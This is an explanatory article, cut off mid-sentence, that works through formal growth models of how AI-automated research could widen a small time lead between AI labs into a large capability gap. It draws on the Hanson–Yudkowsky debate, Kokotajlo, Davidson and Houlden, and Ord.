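# Formal models of how AI-accelerated research compounds a small lead between labs

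## What does it mean for a lead between AI labs to compound?

A lead between two AI labs compounds when being ahead makes a lab faster, which helps it extend its lead. This can happen in AI research because AI systems can help build their successors by writing code, running experiments and suggesting ideas, and the lab with the better system may speed up more. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 over whether this feedback would let one lab pull away from its rivals, and some have since modeled the question mathematically. The dispute also bears on policy. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists the prospect of AI advances feeding back into AI research as one reason given for the view that nations should race to build advanced AI first.

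Suppose one lab, the leader, is three months ahead of another, the follower, and people do nearly all the research at both. The lead then gives the leader a somewhat better model. What advantage would the same three-month lead give once AI systems did much of the research?

### Months ahead and distance ahead

Lead time, written $\tau$, is how many months ago the leader stood where the follower stands now. The capability gap, written $G$, is the distance between the two labs at one moment. To put a number on that distance, let $S$ be a lab's software level: how much AI research work its algorithms get out of a fixed amount of compute, the processing power of its chips. With $L$ for the leader and $F$ for the follower,

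$$S_F(t) = S_L(t-\tau), \qquad G(t) = \ln\frac{S_L(t)}{S_F(t)}.$$

Each doubling adds the same amount to the logarithm, so a gap of 0.69 means the leader's software is twice as good as the follower's, whatever their level.

In this invented example, the lead in time stays at three months while the ratio between the labs' software levels grows. Both labs follow the same path, with the follower three months behind. At first software level doubles every twelve months, so the leader's is $2^{3/12} = 1.19$ times the follower's. Then AI help cuts the leader's doubling time to three months. The follower gets the same speedup three months later, but by then the leader's level has doubled while the follower's has grown by 19%, so the ratio has risen from 1.19 to 2. A later cut to a one-month doubling time raises it to 8.

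| Doubling time, once both labs have reached it | Lead time | Leader's level divided by follower's | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | 1.19 | 0.17 |
| 3 months | 3 months | 2 | 0.69 |
| 1 month | 3 months | 8 | 2.08 |

The follower has lost no time and yet stands much further behind. The gap grew only during the months when the leader ran at the new pace and the follower still ran at the old one. Differentiating the definition of $G$ gives the general rule,

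$$\frac{dG}{dt} = g_L - g_F,$$

where $g$ is the pace of progress, the proportional growth rate of a lab's software level. Once both labs run at the new pace the gap stands still, and only a further acceleration widens it.

Conversely, if the ratio stays at 1.19 while the doubling time falls from twelve months to one, the lead time shrinks from three months to about a week. If the lead time stays at three months instead, the ratio grows severalfold. Saying that a lead grew is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether the lead is measured as a ratio or in time.

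A lead can also compound in a stronger sense, in which $\tau$ itself grows. The follower might reach one software level four months after the leader, and a later level five months after. This requires the follower to progress more slowly at a given software level than the leader did at the same level. A head start alone does not cause this, so the labs must also differ in some other way, such as in their supply of chips or the quality of their researchers.

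### Three forces

When a lab's AI does research, each improvement speeds up the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, illustrated this feedback in his 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). If a wheelbarrow moves at constant speed, a plot of its position against time is a straight line. If its speed is instead proportional to the distance it has already covered, the plot is an exponential curve.

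Improvements get harder to find because researchers tend to pick the easy ones first. Hanson complained that anyone can get growth to infinity on paper by taking two things that speed each other up and leaving out diminishing returns. Real economies have dozens of such loops, and usually, he wrote, "it all adds up to exponential growth", with rare jumps to a faster rate. Runaway growth needs a loop much stronger than the effects that damp it. Later models express that balance as a single number, the returns to software research, $r$.

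The leader's knowledge also reaches the follower. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) lists several ways this happens, including leaks, spies, and selling or using an innovation in a way that makes it easy to copy. Hanson added shared standards, which help a competitor understand and use whatever leaks. A follower that learns a secret can still take years to use it. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb.

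These forces affect the two labs differently. Feedback speeds up both, but the leader gets it earlier. The leader also runs into harder problems first, since it is further along in the same research. Leaked knowledge flows mostly to the lab that lacks it.

### From one machine to a lead of months

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which finds a set of tools that each help to improve the others. It keeps the main improvements to itself and continues improving the tools until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team, which built computer tools to help it build better ones, and in 1968 showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought it failed because effective tools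 need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky attributed the failure partly to weak "recursivity", his word for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. One failed team is weak evidence either way, and Engelbart's tools helped people do research but did none of the research on their own.

The sharper disagreement was over whether growth would be local. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the debate's predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's expectation of "a fast, local increase in capability", where fast meant weeks or hours. He argued that two AI systems of different design that both learn about apples store the knowledge in effectively different languages, and that an improvement to one system's code does not fit the other. The gains from an improvement would then compound only in the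 system that made it. Hanson replied that new technologies begin in a wide variety of styles and converge on standards, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share. He put the chance of a single hand-coded system going from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning at under 1%, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%.

Much of that disagreement is about how fast knowledge reaches the follower. Yudkowsky's argument weakens as rival systems become more alike, and he acknowledged that systems the same programmers had built on one architecture might be able to share what they had learned with a fair amount of work. His argument also concerns transfer between machines, whereas a researcher who changes employers brings ideas along regardless of architecture.

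Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the lead with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from human-level to far beyond it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a fast one can be over in minutes. A lab with a three-month lead would finish a one-day takeoff before its rival began, but the same lead would matter little in a takeoff lasting thirty years.

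The leader might win a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Bostrom's definition of this as enough technological and other superiority to achieve "complete world domination". Bostrom expected growth to steepen after the "crossover", the point where most of the inputs to further improvement come from the AI itself. A chapter summary on the blog Productivity Readers, *Superintelligence* (2020), quotes him as thinking that this steeper growth raises the leading project's chances of gaining such an advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast".

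For the gradual case, Kokotajlo assumed for the sake of argument a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave a chance of 30% or more that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage. He claimed that on several occasions in the last 300 years, one nation could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. If change is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage.

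Kokotajlo sketched a toy model of how a project might get that far ahead. Projects discover innovations and choose whether to publish or hoard each one, and every project can use its own hoard plus everything public. The project with the largest hoard has the most to work with, even though the rest of the world together discovers more, and he concluded that its lead would widen. He assumed that leaks, spying and the pressure to earn money would not speed up along with research. He also equated a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, which looks wrong because his own multipliers give 5 to 50 years. The low end of that range is well short of his 30-year mark.

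Kokotajlo found the larger error himself. In a later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had conflated a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time. In an invented example, a project 300 ideas ahead is three years ahead when its field finds 100 ideas a year, but less than four months ahead when the field finds 1,000 a year. He illustrated the difference with two identical cars entering a motorway ramp three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart.

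That is the case where every project keeps all its discoveries to itself. If the leading project makes only 10% of its new discoveries in-house and takes the other 90% from public sources, the public discoveries also speed up its rival. The leader's lead then grows slightly in terms of progress but shrinks dramatically in terms of time. A lead measured in months therefore shortens as general progress speeds up, unless the leader produces a large part of that progress. Kokotajlo guessed that having 30% of the strategically relevant research inside one corporation at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage, but he offered no calculation for the figure.

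A commenter on the review asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". If dominance depends on what the leader's systems can do that the follower's cannot, a constant lead in time gives the follower little reassurance, because the gap in capability can still grow as progress speeds up.

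### The claim that any gap can only grow

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, describes the most uncompromising current version of the claim that a lead compounds, the "dominance doctrine", without endorsing it. On this view, AI systems will at some point do most or all AI research, and the abilities of human experts will no longer limit it. If compute or energy becomes the limit instead, AI may relieve that too, for example by speeding up chip design and production. The pace of progress then depends solely on how good the best available AI systems are at AI research. Past this threshold, "any gap in AI capabilities between the leading actor and others could only grow", and at an ever faster rate, so whoever crosses it first becomes impossible to catch, even if their lead is small.

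Most of the statements that Amadori and colleagues cite in support are softer than "can only". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* argues that the United States must stay ahead of China, called it "plausible" that a lead of mere months could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. The strongest statement is Anthropic's forecast, in a pitch deck reported by TechCrunch, that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

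The doctrine also conflates the claim that the gap in AI grows with the claim that a large enough gap brings economic and military dominance. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner expects such dominance, with the economies of those in the lead able to "trounce" those behind within at most a decade. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would bring complete domination over the losers. They could be right even if the gap in AI grew without limit, and models of research speed cannot show whether such a gap would bring dominance.

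### What a formal model has to make explicit

Whether "any gap can only grow" is true depends on how the gap is measured. If two labs start with 100 and 80 ideas and both double their stock every year, the difference grows from 20 to 40 to 80, but the ratio stays at 1.25 and $G$ does not change. Ordinary exponential growth is enough to widen the absolute gap, but $G$ increases only if the leader grows at a faster rate than the other lab.

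A modeller then has to specify how each lab's pace depends on how much of the research AI does, how quickly improvements get harder to find, and whether compute is fixed or growing. It also matters whether the labs differ in anything besides timing. Hanson listed "cumulative advantage", in which past wins bring the resources for further wins, among the things that set competitors apart. A leader with twice the chips may pull away even without AI-assisted research.

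Kokotajlo's case required leaks to stay near their present rate while research sped up 10 to 100 times. A commenter on his review suggested that leaks might behave roughly this way because spying and leaking are largely social activities, which need not accelerate when technology does. If they do accelerate, much of the advantage from hoarding disappears.

The phrase "best available AI systems" doesn't specify who has access to them. This matters because a leader that sells access to its systems speeds up the follower's research as well as its own. A leader that withholds access gives up revenue, and Kokotajlo listed the risk of being outcompeted by less secretive projects among the factors that shorten a lead.

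Finally, a lead may stop growing when self-improvement reaches a limit. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to continue until it approached the limits of the available hardware. If both labs face the same limit, the gap may widen for a year and then close as the follower reaches it too. Whether that counts as a compounding lead depends on what the leader could do in that year.

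## How does automated research change one lab's rate of progress?

Most recent models of automated research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how new ideas drive economic growth. In this equation, researchers produce improvements, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

Let $R$ be a lab's research input, the amount of research work under way at one moment. Applied to the lab's software level $S$, Jones's equation gives the pace of progress as

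$$g = \frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = a\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{-\beta},$$

where $a$ is a constant that sets the units.

The parallel-research exponent, $\lambda$, measures how much a lab's pace of research rises when more researchers work at once. If $\lambda$ were 1, doubling the team would double the pace. In practice the pace rises by less, because some of the new researchers repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. Ord (2026) calls this the "stepping-on-toes effect" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, set $\lambda$ at 0.6, so doubling the team multiplies the pace by $2^{0.6} \approx 1.52$.

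The depletion exponent, $\beta$, describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If software doubles while the team stays the same, the pace of progress changes by a factor of $2^{-\beta}$, which is a 29% drop when $\beta$ is 0.5.

A human team of fixed size therefore slows down, and a lab that wants to keep its pace has to keep hiring. The pace holds steady when the gain from hiring cancels the loss from depletion, so that $\lambda g_R = \beta g$, where $g_R$ is the growth rate of the research input. Rearranging gives

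$$g = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_R = r\,g_R.$$

The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is the returns to software research. If the team grows by 10% a year and $r$ is 1.2, software improves by 12% a year. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe $r$ as the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. They count 200 people working for a year as twice the cumulative input of 100 people working for a year. Researchers can estimate $r$ by comparing the historical growth rates of software and research input, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains. If software has improved faster than research input has grown, $r$ is above 1.

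Now suppose that AI systems take over all the research while the lab's compute stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research input then rises in proportion to the software level, $R = kS$, where $k$ depends on how much compute the lab has. Substituting this into the first equation gives

$$g = a\,k^{\lambda}\,S^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

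With $\lambda$ at 0.6 and $\beta$ at 0.5, each doubling of software now raises the pace of progress by 52% through the larger AI workforce and lowers it by 29% because problems get harder, for a net gain of 7%. Progress accelerates whenever $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or equivalently when $r$ is above 1. At $r = 1$ the two effects cancel and software grows at a constant rate. Below 1, progress continues but slows.

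The step $R = kS$ is easy to defend when better software means more copies of the same AI, but harder when it means a cleverer AI, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a cleverer one is worth. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to $S$, and call the assumption "potentially questionable". Davidson and Houlden avoid the problem by defining a doubling of software as any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. This makes the equation true by definition, but anyone putting numbers into it must still convert gains in ability into an equivalent number of copies.

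### Four doublings

The time a doubling takes is inversely proportional to the pace. After each doubling of software, the time needed for the next one therefore changes by a factor of

$$2^{\beta-\lambda} = 2^{\lambda\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}.$$

In the invented example below, $\lambda$ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes 100 days.

| $r$ | $\beta$ | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
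| 0.7 | 0.86 | 100 days | 120 | 143 | 171 | 533 days |
| 1 | 0.60 | 100 days | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 days |
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 100 days | 93 | 87 | 81 | 362 days |

Software ends up 16 times better in every row. By then the pace of progress has roughly halved at $r = 0.7$ and risen by about a third at $r = 1.2$. So an $r$ above 1 does not by itself make progress explosive within a year or two.

The value of $\lambda$ also affects how sharply the pace changes. Chan and colleagues work through an example with $\lambda$ at 1.40 and $\beta$ at 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three subfields of AI research. These values make $r$ about 1.39. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, so the pace is ten times higher after about 17 months. With the same $r$ but a $\lambda$ of 0.6, the tenfold increase takes about three years. A $\lambda$ of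 1.40 also seems odd, since it means that doubling a team would multiply its pace by 2.6.

If $r$ stayed at 1.2 forever, each doubling in the table would take less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into about four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. He traces the result to the equation's assumption that every improvement speeds up research immediately. A real lab has to build and train a new system before that system can do any work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that the software level cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Progress can still accelerate for a while. He finds it plausible that a lab would climb from its human-speed growth rate to a much higher machine-speed one, stay there for some time and then level off.

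This matters little if a doubling takes 100 days, but a lot if it takes a week. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can currently last three months or more, although labs can also improve a model after its main training.

The equation may also fail for very large workforces. Economists have tested it on fields that grow by a few percent a year, and a $\lambda$ that fits a team growing from one thousand people to two thousand may not fit an AI workforce growing from ten million researchers to twenty million. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same condition on $r$ and calls the model "highly simplistic", but also conservative in one respect, because a real lab would probably keep acquiring chips.

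### The jump and the acceleration

Automation can make a lab much faster even if $r$ is below 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about $10^{13}$ tokens (fragments of text) in a day. At 500,000 tokens for a day of one researcher's work, that equals the work of about 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI systems would cost about as much to run as today's systems. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, so replacing them with AI would raise the pace of research at once. This one-off increase is the initial speed-up, and $r$ determines how the pace changes afterwards.

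Suppose two labs' software has been doubling every three months. Automation initially makes the first lab eight times faster, with an $r$ of 0.7, and the second twice as fast, with an $r$ of 1.2. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 at both, each lab completes about 11 doublings in the first year, compared with four a year before automation. By the end of that year, the first lab needs 2.7 months for its next doubling and has almost returned to its old pace, while the second needs three weeks and is still speeding up.

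The total for the year alone would not show which lab was which. Whether progress jumps once or keeps accelerating matters for a lead because, once the follower has made the same jump, only further acceleration widens the gap.

### When people still do part of the work

Everything so far assumes that AI does all the research. If people still have to do some of the tasks, their speed limits how fast research can go. Suppose the tasks must be done in sequence, and AI almost instantly does those that used to take 80% of the time, leaving people the other 20%. Research can then go at most five times faster, and adding AI researchers barely helps. Cutting the human share to 10% raises the limit to ten times. For the feedback to continue, better AI must keep taking over tasks that people still do, instead of only doing its existing tasks faster.

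Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI, they automated software research completely and research in other sectors by 5%, and growth became infinite within six years. Their model covers more than a single lab, since improvements in one sector help the others and higher output funds more research, so it is less informative about what software research could do alone.

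Chan and colleagues point out that data are lacking on which tasks will resist automation and how much those tasks will slow research. By their account of Anthropic's figures, the share of the company's R&D work that AI did on its own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. People are still closely involved in most of the work.

### How much progress would fit into a year?

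Davidson and Houlden used the one-lab model to estimate how large a software intelligence explosion would be. They start when a lab deploys AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times faster than a person. They assume that compute stays fixed from then on and that nobody pauses the work to check its safety or understand it.

Davidson and Houlden model research input as a combination of AI labour $L$ and compute for experiments $C$, $R = (bL)^{\alpha}(cC)^{1-\alpha}$. The constants $b$ and $c$ set the units, and $\alpha$ is the weight of labour, which they set to one half. Doubling the AI workforce now raises the pace by a factor of only $2^{\lambda\alpha}$, because compute for experiments does not grow with it. They write $p$ for $\lambda\alpha$ and define $r$ as $p/\beta$. The doubling-time formula is the same as before, with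 $p$ replacing $\lambda$. With their middle parameter values, each doubling initially takes 97% as long as the last.

They drew four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, $r$ | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for progress before software reaches its limits, in years at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
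| Exponent on AI labour, $p$ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

They compared several sources for the initial speed-up. Surveys of AI researchers gave factors of 10, 21 and 28, depending on how the question was asked. Their own formula gave 15, because 30 times as many researchers multiply the pace by $30^{0.3} = 2.8$ and thinking 30 times faster multiplies it by $30^{0.5} = 5.5$. They chose a lower central estimate of 8, since weaker AI systems would have found some of the easy improvements before full automation. To set their range for $r$, they started with data on image-recognition software and adjusted it several times by judgement.

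Each run of the simulation goes forward one doubling at a time. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so a speed-up of 8 makes the first doubling last about 11 days. The formula gives the length of the next one. After every doubling the program also subtracts a fixed amount from $r$, chosen so that $r$ reaches zero when software hits its limit. A run that begins by accelerating therefore slows down later. Repeating this with many random draws gave the following probabilities:

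| AI progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to 60% and 20%. A year of progress means a year of overall AI progress, from better software and more compute combined. They attribute half of that progress to software, so fitting three years of progress into one requires six years' worth of software improvement. For comparison, ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

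A rough check, which is not in Davidson and Houlden's paper, suggests that the one-year figures come mostly from the initial speed-up. If the pace jumped and then stayed constant, a speed-up of 6 would give three years of progress in one year, and a speed-up of 20 would give ten. The range they chose for the initial speed-up gives a 60% chance of at least 6 and a 17% chance of at least 20, almost the same as the simulated results. Over a year, runs that accelerate and runs that slow down seem to offset each other. Over four months, a constant pace would give a 21% chance of three years of progress and no chance of ten, while the simulations give 41% and 12%, so acceleration matters far more over the shorter period.

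Davidson and Houlden also tried two variants. In the first, the lab uses part of its software gains to shorten its training runs so that they keep up with faster research, and the results barely change. In the second, AI help builds up to full strength over five years. The chance of ten years' progress in one year then rises from 18% to 32%, and the chance of three years' progress in one year rises from 57% to 59%. They suspect the increases come from the more generous inputs they used for that variant, which raised the middle value of $r$ to 1.7 and the room for progress to 14 years.

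They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and warn against trusting the exact numbers. It treats all AI ability as a single quantity and does not describe how AI systems would find improvements. It also leaves out the possibility that a radically new approach to AI emerges or that the current one stops working soon after full automation. Extreme outcomes in both directions are therefore probably more likely than the simulation suggests. The estimates are conservative because the model holds compute fixed, whereas a real lab would probably keep adding chips.

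In a public discussion of the paper, one reader objected that its method was too formal for the evidence behind its inputs. For instance, Davidson and Houlden had guessed that better data could make learning 3 to 300 times more efficient than it is in people, and the reader asked what ruled out 3,000 or 3 million. Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty about the limits of software was much wider than the simulation's range, but argued that an explicit model lets others substitute their own guesses. When another reader questioned the upper end of the range, he reran the simulation with that end raised a million-fold. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed. The three-year result depends more on the initial speed-up, and much of the evidence for that is researchers' guesses about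 how much faster they would work.

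## When does a head start of fixed length become a growing capability gap?

Take two labs that differ only in when they started. Both have the same fixed stock of chips, AI does all the research at both, and no knowledge passes between them. The leader began $\tau$ months before the follower. With each lab's software level counted from 1, the one-lab equation becomes

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = g_0\,S^{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \lambda-\beta = \lambda\left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right),$$

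where $g_0$ is the pace of progress at level 1. The exponent $\varepsilon$ is positive when $r$ is above 1, zero when $r$ is exactly 1 and negative below that. The two-lab derivations and worked numbers that follow are original unless they carry a source's name, though published models contain some close relatives.

### The follower retraces the leader's path

Ord gives the time a lab needs to climb from one level to another, for any law in which the rate of improvement $f(S)$ depends only on the current level. Each small gain $dS$ takes $dS/f(S)$ of time, so the whole climb takes

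$$\int_{S_1}^{S_2}\frac{dS}{f(S)}.$$

This integral doesn't depend on the date or the lab, so if the leader took five months to get from level 1 to level 10, the follower will too. The follower therefore reaches every level exactly $\tau$ months after the leader, whatever $r$ is.

The capability gap is the progress the leader made during those last $\tau$ months:

$$G(t) = \int_{t-\tau}^{t} g_L(s)\,ds \approx g_L\,\tau.$$

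Since the head start $\tau$ is fixed, the capability gap rises and falls with the pace of progress. The gap widens if $r$ is above 1, stays constant if $r$ is 1, and narrows if $r$ is below 1.

Tom Davidson applies the same reasoning to national economies in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a 2025 essay from the research organisation Forethought. He imagines two countries on the same accelerating growth path, with no trade and no copying of technology. One economy starts 50% larger, which at 3% annual growth puts it 14 years ahead. It stays 14 years ahead, but if output eventually doubles every two years, that lead equals seven doublings, making its economy 128 times as large as the other. Under steady exponential growth, it would have stayed 50% larger.

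This contradicts the dominance doctrine's claim that once AI does the research, any gap "could only grow". Amadori and colleagues describe the doctrine as expecting "exponentially compounding" progress in that regime. If progress is literally exponential, then $r$ is 1 and the ratio between two identical labs' software levels stays constant. That ratio grows only if progress is faster than exponential, which full automation does not guarantee. A defender of the doctrine could still point to the absolute difference between the labs' software levels, which often grows even when the ratio shrinks.

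### Ten months with a two-month lead

Solving the equation gives each lab's software level at time $t$ after its own start,

$$\ln S(t) = -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\left(1-\varepsilon g_0 t\right),$$

and, with $t$ counted from the leader's start, the ratio between the labs is

$$\frac{S_L}{S_F} = \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon g_0(t-\tau)}{1-\varepsilon g_0 t}\right)^{1/\varepsilon}.$$

At $r=1$ both expressions reduce to ordinary exponential growth. The table uses $\lambda = 1$, software that initially doubles every two months ($g_0 = 0.347$ per month) and a lead of two months. Time is measured from when the follower is at level 1 and the leader has been working for two months.

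| $r$ | Leader's software divided by follower's, at the start | After 5 months | After 10 months | Leader's doubling time after 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.83 | 1.44 | 1.30 | 5.6 months |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 months |
| 1.2 | 2.09 | 2.90 | 6.8 | 19 days |

The follower is two months behind in every cell. At $r = 0.7$, the leader's software is 11 times better after ten months than when it began, but two months of the leader's work now adds less than half a doubling. At $r = 1.2$, the leader's software is about 1,200 times better than at the start, and the follower's is about 176 times better.

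The bottom row depends heavily on $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 instead of 1, the ratio at $r=1.2$ reaches only 3.1 after ten months. With the exponent of 0.3 that Davidson and Houlden use, it reaches 2.4. So an $r$ slightly above 1 widens the gap, but may not widen it enough over ten months to matter much.

### Why the formula fails above 1

When $\varepsilon$ is positive, the term $1-\varepsilon g_0 t$ eventually reaches zero and the software level becomes infinite. This happens at $t^* = 1/(\varepsilon g_0)$, which for the bottom row is 17.3 months after the leader's start. The follower reaches the same point two months later. By month 14 of the table's clock, the leader's software is about 260 times better than the follower's, and about five weeks later the ratio becomes infinite, which doesn't happen with any real lead.

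Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use the same formula with Chan and colleagues' parameter values and a starting pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. They calculate that the formula reaches infinity in 16.65 months, but treat the values only as an illustration. Chan and colleagues interpret the infinity as the point where the model breaks down.

Ord pointed out that the infinity disappears if new systems take a fixed time to build. Li and colleagues show that if a lab's AI researchers always run on software from $D$ months ago, the logarithm of the software level grows in the long run by a factor of $r$ every $D$ months. Roughly, if the workforce doubles ten times in one period, software doubles $10r$ times in that period, and the workforce doubles $10r$ times in the next.

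Under this law, the follower still retraces the leader's path, so in the long run the gap between them also grows by a factor of $r$ every $D$ months. If $r$ is 1.2 and the delay is three months, roughly the training time that Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives for a new top model, $G$ would eventually grow by 20% a quarter. The gap keeps compounding but remains finite at every date.

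Ord's paper contains another case, $dS/dt = S\ln S$, in which $S$ grows faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity in finite time. The gap between two labs on that path also widens. In general, the gap widens whenever the pace rises with the software level, whether or not the curve has a vertical asymptote.

### One jump or continuing acceleration

A one-time speedup in research when AI takes over the work can also widen a gap. The size of this effect depends on how fast software was improving beforehand. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. This is the midpoint between a doubling time of about eight months for efficiency in training compute and one of about four months for efficiency in running costs.

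With a doubling time of six months, a three-month lead is half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4. If automation then makes research four times faster, the doubling time falls to six weeks and the same lead is two doublings, or a factor of 4. More generally, a speed-up of $f$ raises the ratio to the power $f$, provided the new pace holds for as long as the lead lasts.

The pace stays exactly constant only if $r$ is 1. In the next table, $\lambda$ is 0.6, and both labs speed up fourfold when they reach the same software level, three months apart.

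| $r$ | When the leader automates | When the follower automates | One year after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 42 |

During the first three months, while only the leader has sped up, the ratio grows by a factor of 2.3 in the top row and 3.1 in the bottom row. The large differences between rows appear only after that. At $r = 0.7$, the ratio takes about two years after the follower automates to fall back to 1.4, so even a gap that is certain to close may last long enough for the leader to do what it wants with it.

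Ord lists a wider gap over a rival a few months behind among the dangers of self-improving AI. The one-off jump in the pace of progress at automation is enough to widen the gap, even if progress slows from the first day afterwards. If software had been doubling every three months and the pace then jumped eightfold, which is Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate, a three-month lead would grow from a factor of 2 to a factor of $2^8 = 256$ in about three months, provided the new pace stayed roughly constant. By their definition, that advantage is as useful for research as having 256 times as many AI researchers.

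Someone watching the labs would find it hard to tell early on whether the acceleration would continue. Li and colleagues work out how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish a constant rate of discovery from a rising one. Their ideal observer knows the starting rate and sees every improvement arrive. Their approximation gives about 29 improvements for a 5% error rate, if each improvement makes software 10% better and Chan and colleagues' parameter values hold. That takes around 11 months, by which time software is 16 times better and the predicted infinity is only six months away. Real observers see model releases and benchmark scores, which are much rougher evidence.

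### Growing compute shortens the lead

Labs keep buying chips, which changes the lead time even when both buy at the same rate. The follower reaches each software level later than the leader did, so it has more compute than the leader had at that level.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how large this effect could be for a lab that delays its own development. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, and a lab normally uses half of it for research into new capabilities. A lab that starts a year late has four times as much compute at every stage, so it can reach each milestone exactly a year late using an eighth of its compute instead of half. Gan calls this the replay identity.

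A follower in a race would presumably keep using the full half. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, so research at any given level becomes twice as fast each year. Even if the follower learned nothing from the leader, a six-month lead would then shrink to 2.7 months after a year, and a three-month lead to 1.4 months.

The software gap follows the same rule as before, because at any given date the extra compute speeds up both labs by the same factor, as if time ran faster for both. At $r = 1$, the pace doubles over the year and the lead time roughly halves, so the ratio between the labs stays constant. The gap still widens when $r$ is above 1 and closes when it is below 1. With growing compute, a leader's lead measured in months could therefore shrink while its capability advantage grew.

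Catch-up time, the time the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped, also falls below the lead time. For identical labs with fixed compute, the two are equal. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower that has the leader's compute but is six months behind catches up with a halted leader in 4.4 months. A calculation that ignores leakage and counts only compute growth gives the same result. In Gan's main scenario, the follower does its own research much more slowly and relies mostly on leaked knowledge, and it needs 12 months.

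### Unequal compute

Now let the leader have more chips, with both labs' compute fixed again. At any given software level the leader is faster by a factor of

$$c = \left(\frac{C_L}{C_F}\right)^{\lambda},$$

where $C_L$ and $C_F$ are the two labs' compute. Suppose the labs start together. After $t$ months the follower stands where the leader stood at $t/c$, so the lead time is $(1-1/c)\,t$. If the leader is twice as fast, its lead grows by half a month every month, at any value of $r$. This is a lead that compounds in the stronger sense, with $\tau$ itself increasing, and it comes entirely from the difference in compute.

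The ratio between the software levels behaves differently. When $r$ is below 1, solving the equation shows that $S^{\beta-\lambda}$ rises in a straight line, with a slope proportional to the lab's compute raised to the power $\lambda$. After long enough the starting points no longer matter, and

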